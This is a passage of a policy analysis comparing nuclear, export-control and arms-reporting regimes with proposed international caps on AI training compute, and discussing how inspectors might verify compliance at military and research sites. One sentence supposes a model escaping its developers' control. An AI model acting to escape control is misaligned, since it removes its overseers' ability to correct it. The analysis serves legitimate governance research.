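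Paragraph 14 also relies on a reasonably clear prohibition, because a country using it promises not to make nuclear weapons with the withdrawn material. Governments have agreed no comparable ban for military AI, so the drafters of a compute rule would have to decide what the ministry was promising. For example, it might promise not to use withdrawn chips to train models for civilian sale. Nobody could check this during the withdrawal, but a ministry that broke the promise would have made a false statement.

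### The IAEA as a model for AI verification

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need "something like an IAEA". Mauricio Baker, an AI verification researcher, published a study of nuclear arms control the same year and concluded that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, if governments prepared for it. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the British think tank Chatham House disagreed in their article *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

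In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out in more detail what inspectors would have to establish. Inspectors would have to check that declared uses of compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers only large-scale use, defined as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

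Compute withdrawn under a paragraph 14 rule would not fit either half of this scheme, because its existence would be declared but its use would not. Inspectors would have to accept that they could not check a known amount of compute, and that amount would limit how reliable the rest of the system could be. Inspectors could still rule out the largest prohibited runs if a country withdrew a twentieth of its chips, but if it withdrew half, even careful checks on the rest would prove very little.

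Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Chip logs and intercepted data could show what a defence ministry was running, so it would probably refuse them on withdrawn machines. It might accept a power meter outside the building, which could show when the chips were busy, and even that is more than paragraph 14 would require. They acknowledge that many of the technical measures do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

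Critics of the IAEA model can also point to Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA developed the Additional Protocol largely in response. Unlike enrichment plants and reactors, which are specialised facilities, a hidden compute cluster may look like any other data centre, although its electricity use would be hard to conceal completely.

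Slow negotiation is another difficulty. Paragraph 14 dates from the early 1970s, but no state has completed an arrangement under it, and Australia's talks have continued through more than one generation of AI chips. That delay is tolerable for a submarine due in the 2030s, but a defence ministry that wanted to start a training run next month would not wait five years for an inspectorate's agreement. A compute rule would therefore need a standard form and a short deadline instead of separate negotiations.

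The most serious political objection is that the IAEA's strictest duties fall on countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the countries with the most advanced systems. The United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states and know how a national security exclusion works. They would have strong reasons to ask for the American version, which does not require reporting a military total, while other countries followed paragraph 14.

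Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other governments can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, and they suggest that AI inspectors could do the same. Under a version of paragraph 14 for AI, refusal would no longer be evidence of a violation, because a ministry that had properly withdrawn its chips would be entitled to refuse.

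## Arms transfers and dual-use exports: exceptions and reports

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain items to certain countries or customers. They cover weapons and dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses, such as AI chips. Like AI laws, they include exceptions for governments and researchers. But an exporter that does not need a licence usually still has to declare the shipment and keep records, whereas a firm relying on the EU AI Act's military exclusion does not have to file anything.

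### Licences, exceptions and uncontrolled items

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use exports. Its regulations list the items it controls and the destinations for which each one needs a licence. *Part 740* of these regulations sets out licence exceptions, which let a company export, on stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a licence. No exception is needed for an item that requires no licence for its destination, or for information that the regulations do not cover.

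| Position | Example | Who decides | What the exporter must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence required | AI chips for a local cloud company in Singapore | BIS, before shipment | Apply, declare the export and keep records |
| Licence exception | Equipment for an American military base abroad | The exporter, by checking the conditions | Give the exception's code in any export declaration and keep records |
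| No licence required | AI chips for a German university | The exporter, by checking the lists | Usually declare the export, and keep records |
| Outside the regulations | Research results that a university intends to publish | The researcher | Nothing |

An exporter that uses an exception certifies that it has met the conditions. BIS does not approve the claim in advance, but a false certification is itself a violation. Exporters must generally keep their records for five years, so investigators can check the claim later.

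BIS also keeps some control over shipments it has not reviewed. It can revoke an exception without notice, stop a shipment, or order the unloading of goods already in transit. It can also require a particular exporter to notify it before using any exception, so it can monitor a company it distrusts without delaying other exporters.

### The exception for governments

License Exception GOV covers exports for government use. *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the regulation's online text on eCFR, applies the exception to items that American agencies, including the armed forces, send or receive solely for their official use. An agency cannot use the exception to forward goods for a private party.

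GOV is stricter on contractors than the EU AI Act, whose military exclusion applies to any type of entity. Contractors can use the part of GOV for agencies only if they provide administrative, managerial, scientific or technical support inside a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision. Other companies can export on an agency's behalf under separate conditions. For example, if the item is solely for the agency's use, the company needs a contract with the agency, and the recipient must be a US person.

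A company can use GOV to export items for a joint programme with a foreign government only if the head of the responsible American agency, or a designee, authorises it in writing. The authorisation must specify the items, who will receive and use them, and any restrictions. The company must then name GOV in its export declaration and confirm that it has the agency's documents. Before reselling the items or sending them to another user, it must get any further authorisation the regulations require.

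A similar letter from the ministry, naming the system and its permitted users, would help with the EU's military exclusion. It would support a firm's claim to the exclusion without describing what the system could do. Without it, the AI Office would have to check the claim against the contract or ask the ministry.

GOV also covers "cooperating governments", the governments of a listed group of mainly allied countries plus Singapore and Taiwan. Exporters can send them items for official use on their territory or for military use, and can supply NATO agencies. This part of GOV does not require a letter from the foreign ministry. It excludes some sensitive items, including items the United States controls to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

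The GOV exception is narrower for AI chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2025 text, exporters can use it only for the US government when the destination is one of most countries that raise national security or missile concerns or are under an American arms embargo. An allied army can therefore qualify for the exception when chips are delivered at home, but not when they are delivered to its base in one of those countries.

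### Research exclusions in American and European export law

The American rule on fundamental research is an exclusion in the strict sense. *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), places the results of such research outside the regulations if the researcher intends to publish them. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that the research qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Published information is already outside the regulations, apart from some encryption code, so BIS has little reason to control research intended for publication.

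Researchers can rely on this exclusion without filing anything, but it covers only technology and software. A university that publishes all its results may still need a licence to receive AI chips. The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology or software that researchers receive to do their work.

An intention to publish is easier to check than the EU AI Act's test of whether science is a model's sole purpose, because outsiders can eventually see whether a paper appeared. But the publication test would work badly as an exemption from AI law. Export law exempts research because everyone will be able to read it, whereas AI law usually begins to apply when a developer releases a model. A laboratory that planned to publish a dangerous model's parameters would have a good claim to exemption under export law's approach but a poor one under AI law's.

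The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation also exempts basic scientific research from its controls on technology. It defines such research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, not primarily for a practical purpose. This test is therefore closer to the AI Act's, and the exemption does not cover hardware either.

The EU covers lower-risk exports to certain countries with general authorisations, which work much like American licence exceptions. A company can ship without applying for its own licence, but it may have to register with its national authority and report what it has sent.

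The European Commission must also publish an annual report on dual-use exports, using information from the member states, that covers the number and value of authorisations as well as refusals. Governments can protect commercial secrets and information about defence or national security, so the report is mostly totals. The Commission cannot count basic research, because researchers do not apply for permission to do it. A similar report on the AI Act's defence and research exclusions would have the same problem.

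### Reports on arms transfers

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets common standards for international transfers of conventional weapons. It does not apply when a state moves weapons across a border for its own use and still owns them. A government can therefore send tanks to its troops abroad without treating the move as an export. If it later gives the tanks to the host country, the treaty applies.

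This exclusion depends on who owns and uses the weapons, and a change of owner is normally recorded in a contract or another document. A compute exemption based on ownership would be easier to check than one based on purpose, but it would not cover a ministry that trained models on rented chips. It would also exempt everything a ministry did on its own machines, including work for civilian customers.

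The Arms Trade Treaty requires states to keep national records of the exports it covers and to report their exports and imports every year. They may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. The treaty does not require them to disclose that they have done so, although the recommended reporting form includes a question about it. A reader who finds no aircraft in a report may not know whether the country exported none or withheld the figure.

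A state can also restrict its whole report to the treaty's other parties. More states do this now than in the treaty's early years, and a smaller share of states report at all. Governments can still use confidential reports to compare their figures, but journalists and researchers cannot.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms began in the early 1990s. Governments can voluntarily report to it how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they have exported and imported. Because both sides of a sale can report it, the seller's report may reveal a transfer that the buyer left out. Their figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when one country counts a weapon on delivery and the other when ownership changes.

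Participation in the register is well below its peak in the early 2000s, and political disputes can interrupt it. China stopped reporting for several years because the United States was including arms sales to Taiwan in its reports. The register also invites governments to report the weapons they already hold and those they buy from domestic manufacturers. This would be the closest equivalent to a national chip inventory, but governments have less reason to provide it because no foreign buyer or seller will report the same weapons.

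The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use items. They confidentially exchange information about arms deliveries to countries outside the group. For dual-use items, they share information about licences they have refused and, for the more sensitive items, exports they have approved.

To supply information for these exchanges, the United States requires companies to report some exports made under licence exceptions. A company can therefore have to report a shipment for which it did not need a licence. BIS can also suspend an exception to meet American commitments under the arrangement.

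### The American chip rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, American rules required licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also required licences to send chips anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. From 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of destinations because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere.

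Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence. But the exporter must report these transactions to BIS each month, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

The rule also covers the remote use of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from the restricted countries. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100:

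16-bit format: 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

8-bit format: 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number of chips, citing TechCrunch. TPP adjusts for the number format, so it avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 US cluster-reporting proposal. The new threshold is also far lower than the roughly 100,000 H100s in that proposal. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

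Data centres cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among connected sites, because the rule counts sites together if they share resources and work as a unified whole (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a company outside the restricted countries rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer.

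Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception to this licence requirement for compute used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must send BIS an online report, which Katten says must include the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks the supplier made. The report therefore gives both the purpose and the capacity of the exempt computing, unlike the inventories that American civilian agencies publish.

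It is less clear how long existing services can rely on this exemption. Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, but the exemption itself has no such limit. The report describes only the intended use, so BIS would still have to find out whether the customer's use had changed.

### One chip shipment to three recipients

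Suppose an American company ships 1,000 H100s in December 2026. The table compares recipients in Singapore, one of the five added destinations, with recipients in Germany. None of the recipients has an American parent or customers from restricted countries.

| Recipient | Singapore | Germany | Paper trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cloud firm | Licence required; BIS decides case by case | No licence required | Export declaration and records, including the firm's checks on its customers; a licence application in Singapore |
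| Defence ministry | Licence required unless GOV applies | No licence required, so GOV is unnecessary | Export declaration and records; the GOV code or a licence number in Singapore |
| University | Licence required; the research exclusion does not cover chips | No licence required | Export declaration and records; a licence application in Singapore |

If the cloud firm in Singapore had an American parent, the exporter would not need a licence but would have to file a monthly report. If the firm were in Germany, the requirements would depend on its customers. If it rented 800 of the chips to a Chinese company, it would exceed the new limit of 12 million TPP.

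A smaller rental could also require a licence. Katten reports that BIS considers an older rule to apply when a company from a restricted country is the primary remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its capacity. If the 1,000 chips were the German firm's entire data centre, renting 600 of them to a Chinese company would trigger that rule. In a much larger data centre, the same 600 chips would fall below both limits.

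The exporter must also ask about these customers. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its checks, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the problem. An exporter that ships without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use will need authorisation.

Singapore's defence ministry is the hardest case because it is unclear whether a limit on the GOV exception applies to Singapore. Singapore's government is on GOV's list of cooperating governments, and chips for the ministry's official use fit the exception's general wording. But Part 740 limits GOV to American government use for AI chips sent to many destinations where exports need a licence, and the November rule amended Part 740. The exporter needs a licence if the limit now includes Singapore. Otherwise, it can probably rely on GOV and certify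 that it has met the conditions.

The university in Singapore might have obtained the chips more easily under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that small orders, such as those from universities and research organisations, would not need a licence. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November replacement removed the exception for low processing performance. The university can still publish its research without a licence, but that does not help it obtain the chips.

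### Records without prior approval

In all three German cases, the exporter can ship without asking permission but must declare what it sent and to whom. A compute law could treat exempt training the same way. A contractor could train a model for a defence ministry without a regulator's approval, but it would have to keep the kind of private note suggested earlier for the EU's exclusions and record in it the amount of compute used.

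Governments could object that a spy who stole even a private record would learn about the programme. That is a reason to limit what the record contains and where the contractor keeps it, but a weaker reason to have no record, because the contractor already needs contracts, invoices and technical logs to do the work.

Export records are also easier to verify than a contractor's own file would be, because both the seller and the buyer keep them. A chip company has its own reasons to record a sale accurately, including payment and warranties. A cloud company could similarly record the exempt compute it supplied to a ministry. But if a ministry trained models on machines it already owned, no supplier could confirm how much compute each run took.

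### Use after delivery

Arms and export controls mostly record movements across borders, but training happens after the chips arrive. The 1,000 H100s in the example could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in four years at 40% utilisation, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The export declaration would not show how the German ministry used them. An American agency that bought the chips from an American supplier and used them in the United States would not file an export declaration.

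The November rule narrows this gap for some customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the use of their computing capacity changes. The data centre's owner or operator may then have to apply, even if it had no part in the original export. GOV already contained a small precedent for this control. Nationals of certain countries need BIS's approval to use, even remotely, some computers upgraded with parts exported under the exception.

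BIS's power to control remote use this widely is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its authority, which suggests it saw a need for new legislation. BIS now calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls on chips.

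Even if the rule survives a legal challenge, its requirements depend mainly on who benefits from the computing. The German ministry could switch its 1,000 chips from weather forecasting to training a military model without telling BIS, but it would need authorisation if it began providing more than 750 of them to a Chinese company.

Export controls can also restrict a trained model, whatever chips its developer used. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied them to frontier AI models for the first time, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens alone, so it disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the restriction after 18 days. Such a restriction would not reveal a model that an American agency had trained and kept for its own American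 staff.

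## Military and research compute in proposed AI agreements

An international cap on training compute would cover models that export controls miss, such as one that a military trains domestically for its own use, unless the agreement exempted them. Researchers disagree about what to exempt. One proposal lets a single international body train above the cap, another binds every state and exempts only approved kinds of project, and a third approach excludes military work from the agreement altogether. No government has agreed to such a cap.

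### One joint body above the cap

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote a policy paper proposing a worldwide compute cap that would exempt only one developer, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) run jointly by its member states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

An army or a university could not claim this exemption itself and would have to persuade the consortium to do the training. The rule would be easy to apply because any very large run outside the consortium would break it, so inspectors would never have to decide whether a project counted as defence or science. Miotti and a colleague also drafted a treaty text for the cap, but it does not mention the consortium.

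Critics object that a model's danger does not depend on who trains it. If governments set the cap low enough to be confident that every model near it is safe, some models above it will also be safe, and governments will want to train them for projects they consider vital. If they set the cap at the point where they can no longer be confident that models are safe, the consortium cannot be confident either. On this view, a cap should have no exceptions, which would also make it easier for a government to defend to the public.

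Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make very advanced AI share human values.

The objection is convincing for accidents, since a model that escapes its developers' control could do the same damage whoever built it. It is weaker for theft and rushed development, because one guarded site is easier to protect than twenty, and a developer without rivals has less reason to skip safety tests. The case for the consortium therefore depends on which of these risks governments most want the cap to reduce.

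### A cap that binds armies as well

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before starting them, and could do smaller runs freely.

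The cluster of 25,000 H100s in the earlier examples would reach the reporting threshold in about 17 minutes and the ban threshold in 28 hours. A defence ministry that used the cluster to adapt an existing open model would reach the lower ban threshold in under three hours.

Under the draft agreement, each government would promise not to carry out a banned training run itself and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The American state laws, by contrast, apply only to a "person" and so do not cover government agencies. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so claiming a harmless purpose would not exempt a run.

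The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Every 90 days, each government would update a register of these clusters, listing their locations and the number and type of chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many. At 50% utilisation in an 8-bit format, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

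Public research would have no general exemption under the draft agreement. Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, took 6.7 times as much compute as the draft would allow. The draft even restricts some research that needs hardly any compute, such as work on methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose models, because better methods weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The EU AI Act takes roughly the opposite approach and exempts research based on its scientific purpose, regardless of what the result might make possible.

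### Who grants the carve-outs

MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agreement's director-general considers safe. Some of these activities could involve supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft's two versions differ on who decides. *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a two-thirds vote of an Executive Council. In the longer paper, a technical body grants the exception and any member of the Council can veto it. The Council's first members would be the United States and China.

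| | Scher and colleagues | *Article IV*, online version |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the cap | Granted by the technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member | Two-thirds vote of the Council |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend the period |
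| Information about declared runs | Shared with the United States and China | Kept by the agency unless it finds a violation |

If the Pentagon wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, under the paper's version a Chinese inspector in the data centre would check the training code and decide whether the run could start. Under the online version, an international agency would see the code, but China might never hear of the run. Neither version lists defence among the exceptions, so a larger military project would have to qualify as another safe activity. China could veto that project under the paper's version, but under the online version no country could block it alone if the Council had at least three members.

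The argument against Miotti's consortium is weaker against these exceptions, because they depend on what the model does. A model that steers a car is probably less dangerous than a general-purpose one, no matter who trains it, and inspectors with the code and data could check that it is what the developer claims. MIRI does not rule out a joint project forever, and suggests that creating a globally monitored one could be among the conditions for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades later.

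### Different checks for sensitive sites

Both versions let inspectors treat a site differently depending on how likely it is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. *Article VII* of the online version, which covers checks on how chips are used, states only this principle. The paper adds that sensitive sites might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues say armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. They want to accommodate this but still require evidence that nobody is using these sites for banned training.

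A ministry could not refuse checks outright. If the available checks couldn't give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off, and inspectors would have to be able to confirm that they stayed off. A secret site could therefore be checked differently, but on paper it would have to meet the same standard of proof. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries might see lighter checks for some sites as unfair.

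The paper's version also has a weakness in how it handles suspected violations. The Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own bases. Under the chemical weapons treaty, blocking an inspection requires a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council.

### Leaving military sites out

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues took the third approach, proposing an international organisation that would certify countries' oversight of civilian AI but leave military AI aside. One of their models was the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose founding treaty covers civil aircraft but not those used by the military, customs or police. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI also leaves out national defence.

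The practical argument for this approach is that governments would find such an agreement easier to join. They would not have to open weapons programmes to foreign inspectors, and they could start work on civilian AI safety before agreeing on how to handle military AI.

A military exemption works for aviation because an unregulated fighter jet does not make a passenger plane's engines less safe. It could work equally well for an agreement on the safety of AI products. But a cap is meant to stop anyone from creating a certain kind of model, so a single training run at an exempt site would defeat it. A government could evade the cap by moving its chips onto a military base, or by giving an AI company a defence contract and a building on one.

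Just 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass MIRI's limit in 29 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. Limiting the number of chips at excluded sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its one-tonne limit on certain chemicals, would reduce the problem, but someone would have to enter the sites to count the chips.

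### Separating AI data centres from military bases

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because it could make verification much more difficult. An inspector who has to cross a missile base to count chips will see things unrelated to AI, which gives the host country a defensible reason to refuse entry. Housing the chips at a separate site would remove that reason, even if the defence ministry still owned them and kept its programs secret.

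The draft by Scher and colleagues asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. As a precedent, they cite START I, the 1991 arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which made monitoring easier by prohibiting the two countries from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

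A defence ministry would have two good objections to a separate, declared site. It would have to duplicate the guards, secure communications and cleared staff that bases already have, and it would be an easier target. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage, because other countries could disable the chips of a government that broke the agreement, but that government's own military would be unlikely to agree. The American plan for high-security AI facilities under NSPM-11 shows that at least one government is giving priority to protection.

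Separation would probably be easiest for large training clusters, which don't have to be near troops or weapons. It makes less sense for small sets of chips that run trained models at a command post. MIRI's draft would require even those to be declared if they exceeded 16 H100s.

### How inspectors could check a secret site

Four methods could show whether a sensitive site is keeping to a cap while protecting some of its secrets. The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long each method would take to become usable.

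| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Time needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The site's declaration, chip identifiers, camera footage | Number and type of chips | Less than a year | What the chips are doing |
| Measuring power and network traffic | Meter readings, compared with those from approved work | A match, or a warning that the work has changed | Less than two years | The data or purpose |
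| Rerunning selected work | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Whether the declared work really took place | One to five years | Work the site did not declare |
| Signed statements from chips | The chip's activity and an agreed rule | A statement that the chip kept to the rule | Two to five years | What happens on chips without the device |

The simplest method is to count the chips. Inspectors check the identifiers of a random sample against the site's register, and cameras pointed at the racks show whether anyone removes chips between visits. The count gives an upper limit on the site's computation without revealing which programs it runs. Inspectors could also check chips remotely by timing how quickly each one responds to signals from servers in known places. A ministry might prefer this because it would reveal only each chip's approximate location, but it would not work at a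 site with no outside connection.

#### Power and network traffic

Meters might distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), because training usually keeps chips busier. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of the chips' peak speed and inference uses 20%. A government could disguise training as inference by running it at half speed. Training would then take twice as long, but a government determined to cheat might accept the delay.

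Scher and Thiergart's remedy is to let inspectors see the code once. The inspectors record the site's power use and traffic while it runs an approved task, then monitor only those readings and ask to see the code again if they change. This could suit an intelligence agency, because a model answering questions about sport probably produces much the same readings as one answering questions about cyberattacks. The agency could demonstrate the model on harmless questions and keep the real ones secret. Earlier experiments succeeded in recognising tasks from such readings, but nobody in them was trying to disguise the task. Baker and colleagues also list predicting the power a given task should use on a given cluster as an unsolved problem.

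Inspectors could also restrict the network instead of only watching it. They could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but not the much larger volume of updates to the model that chips exchange during a big training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with existing equipment and without access to code, although it could prevent legitimate work with video or images, and better methods of distributed training could get round it.

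How well it works depends on the cap. At 40% utilisation, a single group of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 226 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Under MIRI's draft, the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need a second check.

#### Rerunning work in a trusted facility

A site keeps a full record of each training run so that inspectors can rerun parts of it. The record includes the code, data, settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors choose a few short segments and repeat them on other chips. If the results match the saved copies, the declared run probably took place as described. The facility could report only "match" or "no match", or confirm one further fact, such as the model's size.

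The record contains the information a defence ministry most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart say that in some futures a government might guard it as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Both sides would have to trust that the chips in the facility used for rerunning had no hidden way of leaking it, and building such a facility could take years of joint work. The online version of MIRI's draft would have the rerunning done at the international agency's own facility, while the paper does not specify where.

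Even a perfect match may not account for all the compute used, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. Unless inspectors can confirm that the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP was repetition, the developer could have used it for undeclared work, with five times the compute that MIRI's draft would allow for a single run.

Inspectors can combine the methods by adding up all the chip time they have verified and checking whether the rest would be enough for a banned run. A ministry with 10,000 H100s running all year at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could leave up to 79% of that chip time unexplained and still rule out a hidden run above 10²⁶ FLOP. They could leave only 8% unexplained under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 0.8% under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. A low cap therefore allows almost no unexplained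 military work, which gives a government that wants secrecy a reason to argue for a high one.

#### Chips that issue a signed statement

*Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines devices called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A small secure processor sits beside each AI chip inside a case designed to resist tampering. The processor checks the chip's activity against an agreed rule and issues a digitally signed statement. The signature shows which device produced the statement and that nobody has altered it.

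Aarne and Petrie suggest using these devices in government or even military data centres that are air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks. The model, data and code would stay inside. Only "minimal, verifiable statements of compliance" would leave, for instance that no training run had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. If the devices recorded nearly all the work at the site, they could also support the claim that no large undeclared run had taken place there.

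Research sites could use the same method. In another example, a biology laboratory handles dangerous data and needs powerful chips to analyse it. The devices could confirm that the laboratory was doing ordinary analysis and not training a powerful model on the data, without revealing what it was studying. The laboratory would also have to show that the data never left the building.

The hardest part is getting rival governments to trust the same device. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a foreign army would suspect the same of an American security processor. One solution is to use two processors, one from each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63%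 chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on secure chips and still expected them to take another two to five years. The agreement in their paper would also let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify compliance, an option the online version does not mention. An army might accept a device that reports on its chips, but it is much less likely to accept one that lets a foreign government help disable them during a crisis.

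If the devices only report, a government can stop providing statements at any time, and other countries would have to respond with sanctions or other pressure. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that devices at selected sites reveal nothing about data centres without them, so the statements are of limited value unless inspectors also know where the country's other chips are.

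## Does reporting exempt compute separately make oversight easier?

A regulator can estimate how many chips are missing from all declarations with a single sum:

chips estimated to exist = regulated chips declared + exempt chips declared + residual

The regulator has to estimate the total number of chips from independent evidence, such as chip makers' sales and customs records, and then subtract the chips that have been declared. The remainder includes chips used under an exclusion like the EU AI Act's, along with any that a company is hiding. Separate reporting would keep the exemption but require its users to report how many chips it covers, so the regulator could count those chips separately.

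No law described so far provides all these figures, though the revoked US requirement to report large clusters came closest. Reporting the total amount of exempt compute would therefore make oversight easier only if regulated firms also declared their chips.

### An invented country with a million chips

Suppose an invented country holds 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, give or take 50,000, and its regulated firms declare 800,000.

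| H100-equivalents | Without an exempt total | With an exempt total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated to exist | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Declared by regulated firms | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Declared as exempt | Unknown | 170,000 |
| Residual | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| Residual allowing for the error | 150,000 to 250,000 | 0 to 80,000 |

Without an exempt total, the regulator cannot account for the residual of 200,000 chips. They could belong to the defence ministry, universities, small firms or a company with a secret cluster, and some could still be in warehouses. Once exempt users declare 170,000, the residual falls to 30,000, which is smaller than the error in the estimate, so the regulator no longer has a particular reason to think chips are missing.

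Separate reporting helps here because the exempt total is much larger than the error. If firms had declared 950,000 chips and exempt users 20,000, the residual would have fallen from 50,000 to 30,000. The error would still have been 50,000, so the regulator would have learned very little.

An overstated exempt total can also hide an undeclared cluster. Suppose the ministry really has 130,000 chips, and a company it favours has 40,000 that it hasn't declared. If the ministry declares 170,000, the residual is still 30,000. The regulator could discover the false figure only by checking the ministry's chips.

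Even if every declaration is honest, the error alone leaves room for a very large training run. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 16 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To rule out a hidden year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator would need to be sure that no more than about 7,900 chips, or 0.8% of the country's stock, were missing. The sum is therefore much more useful for detecting that a large share of a country's compute is unexplained than for ruling out a single illegal run.

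### How well outsiders can count chips

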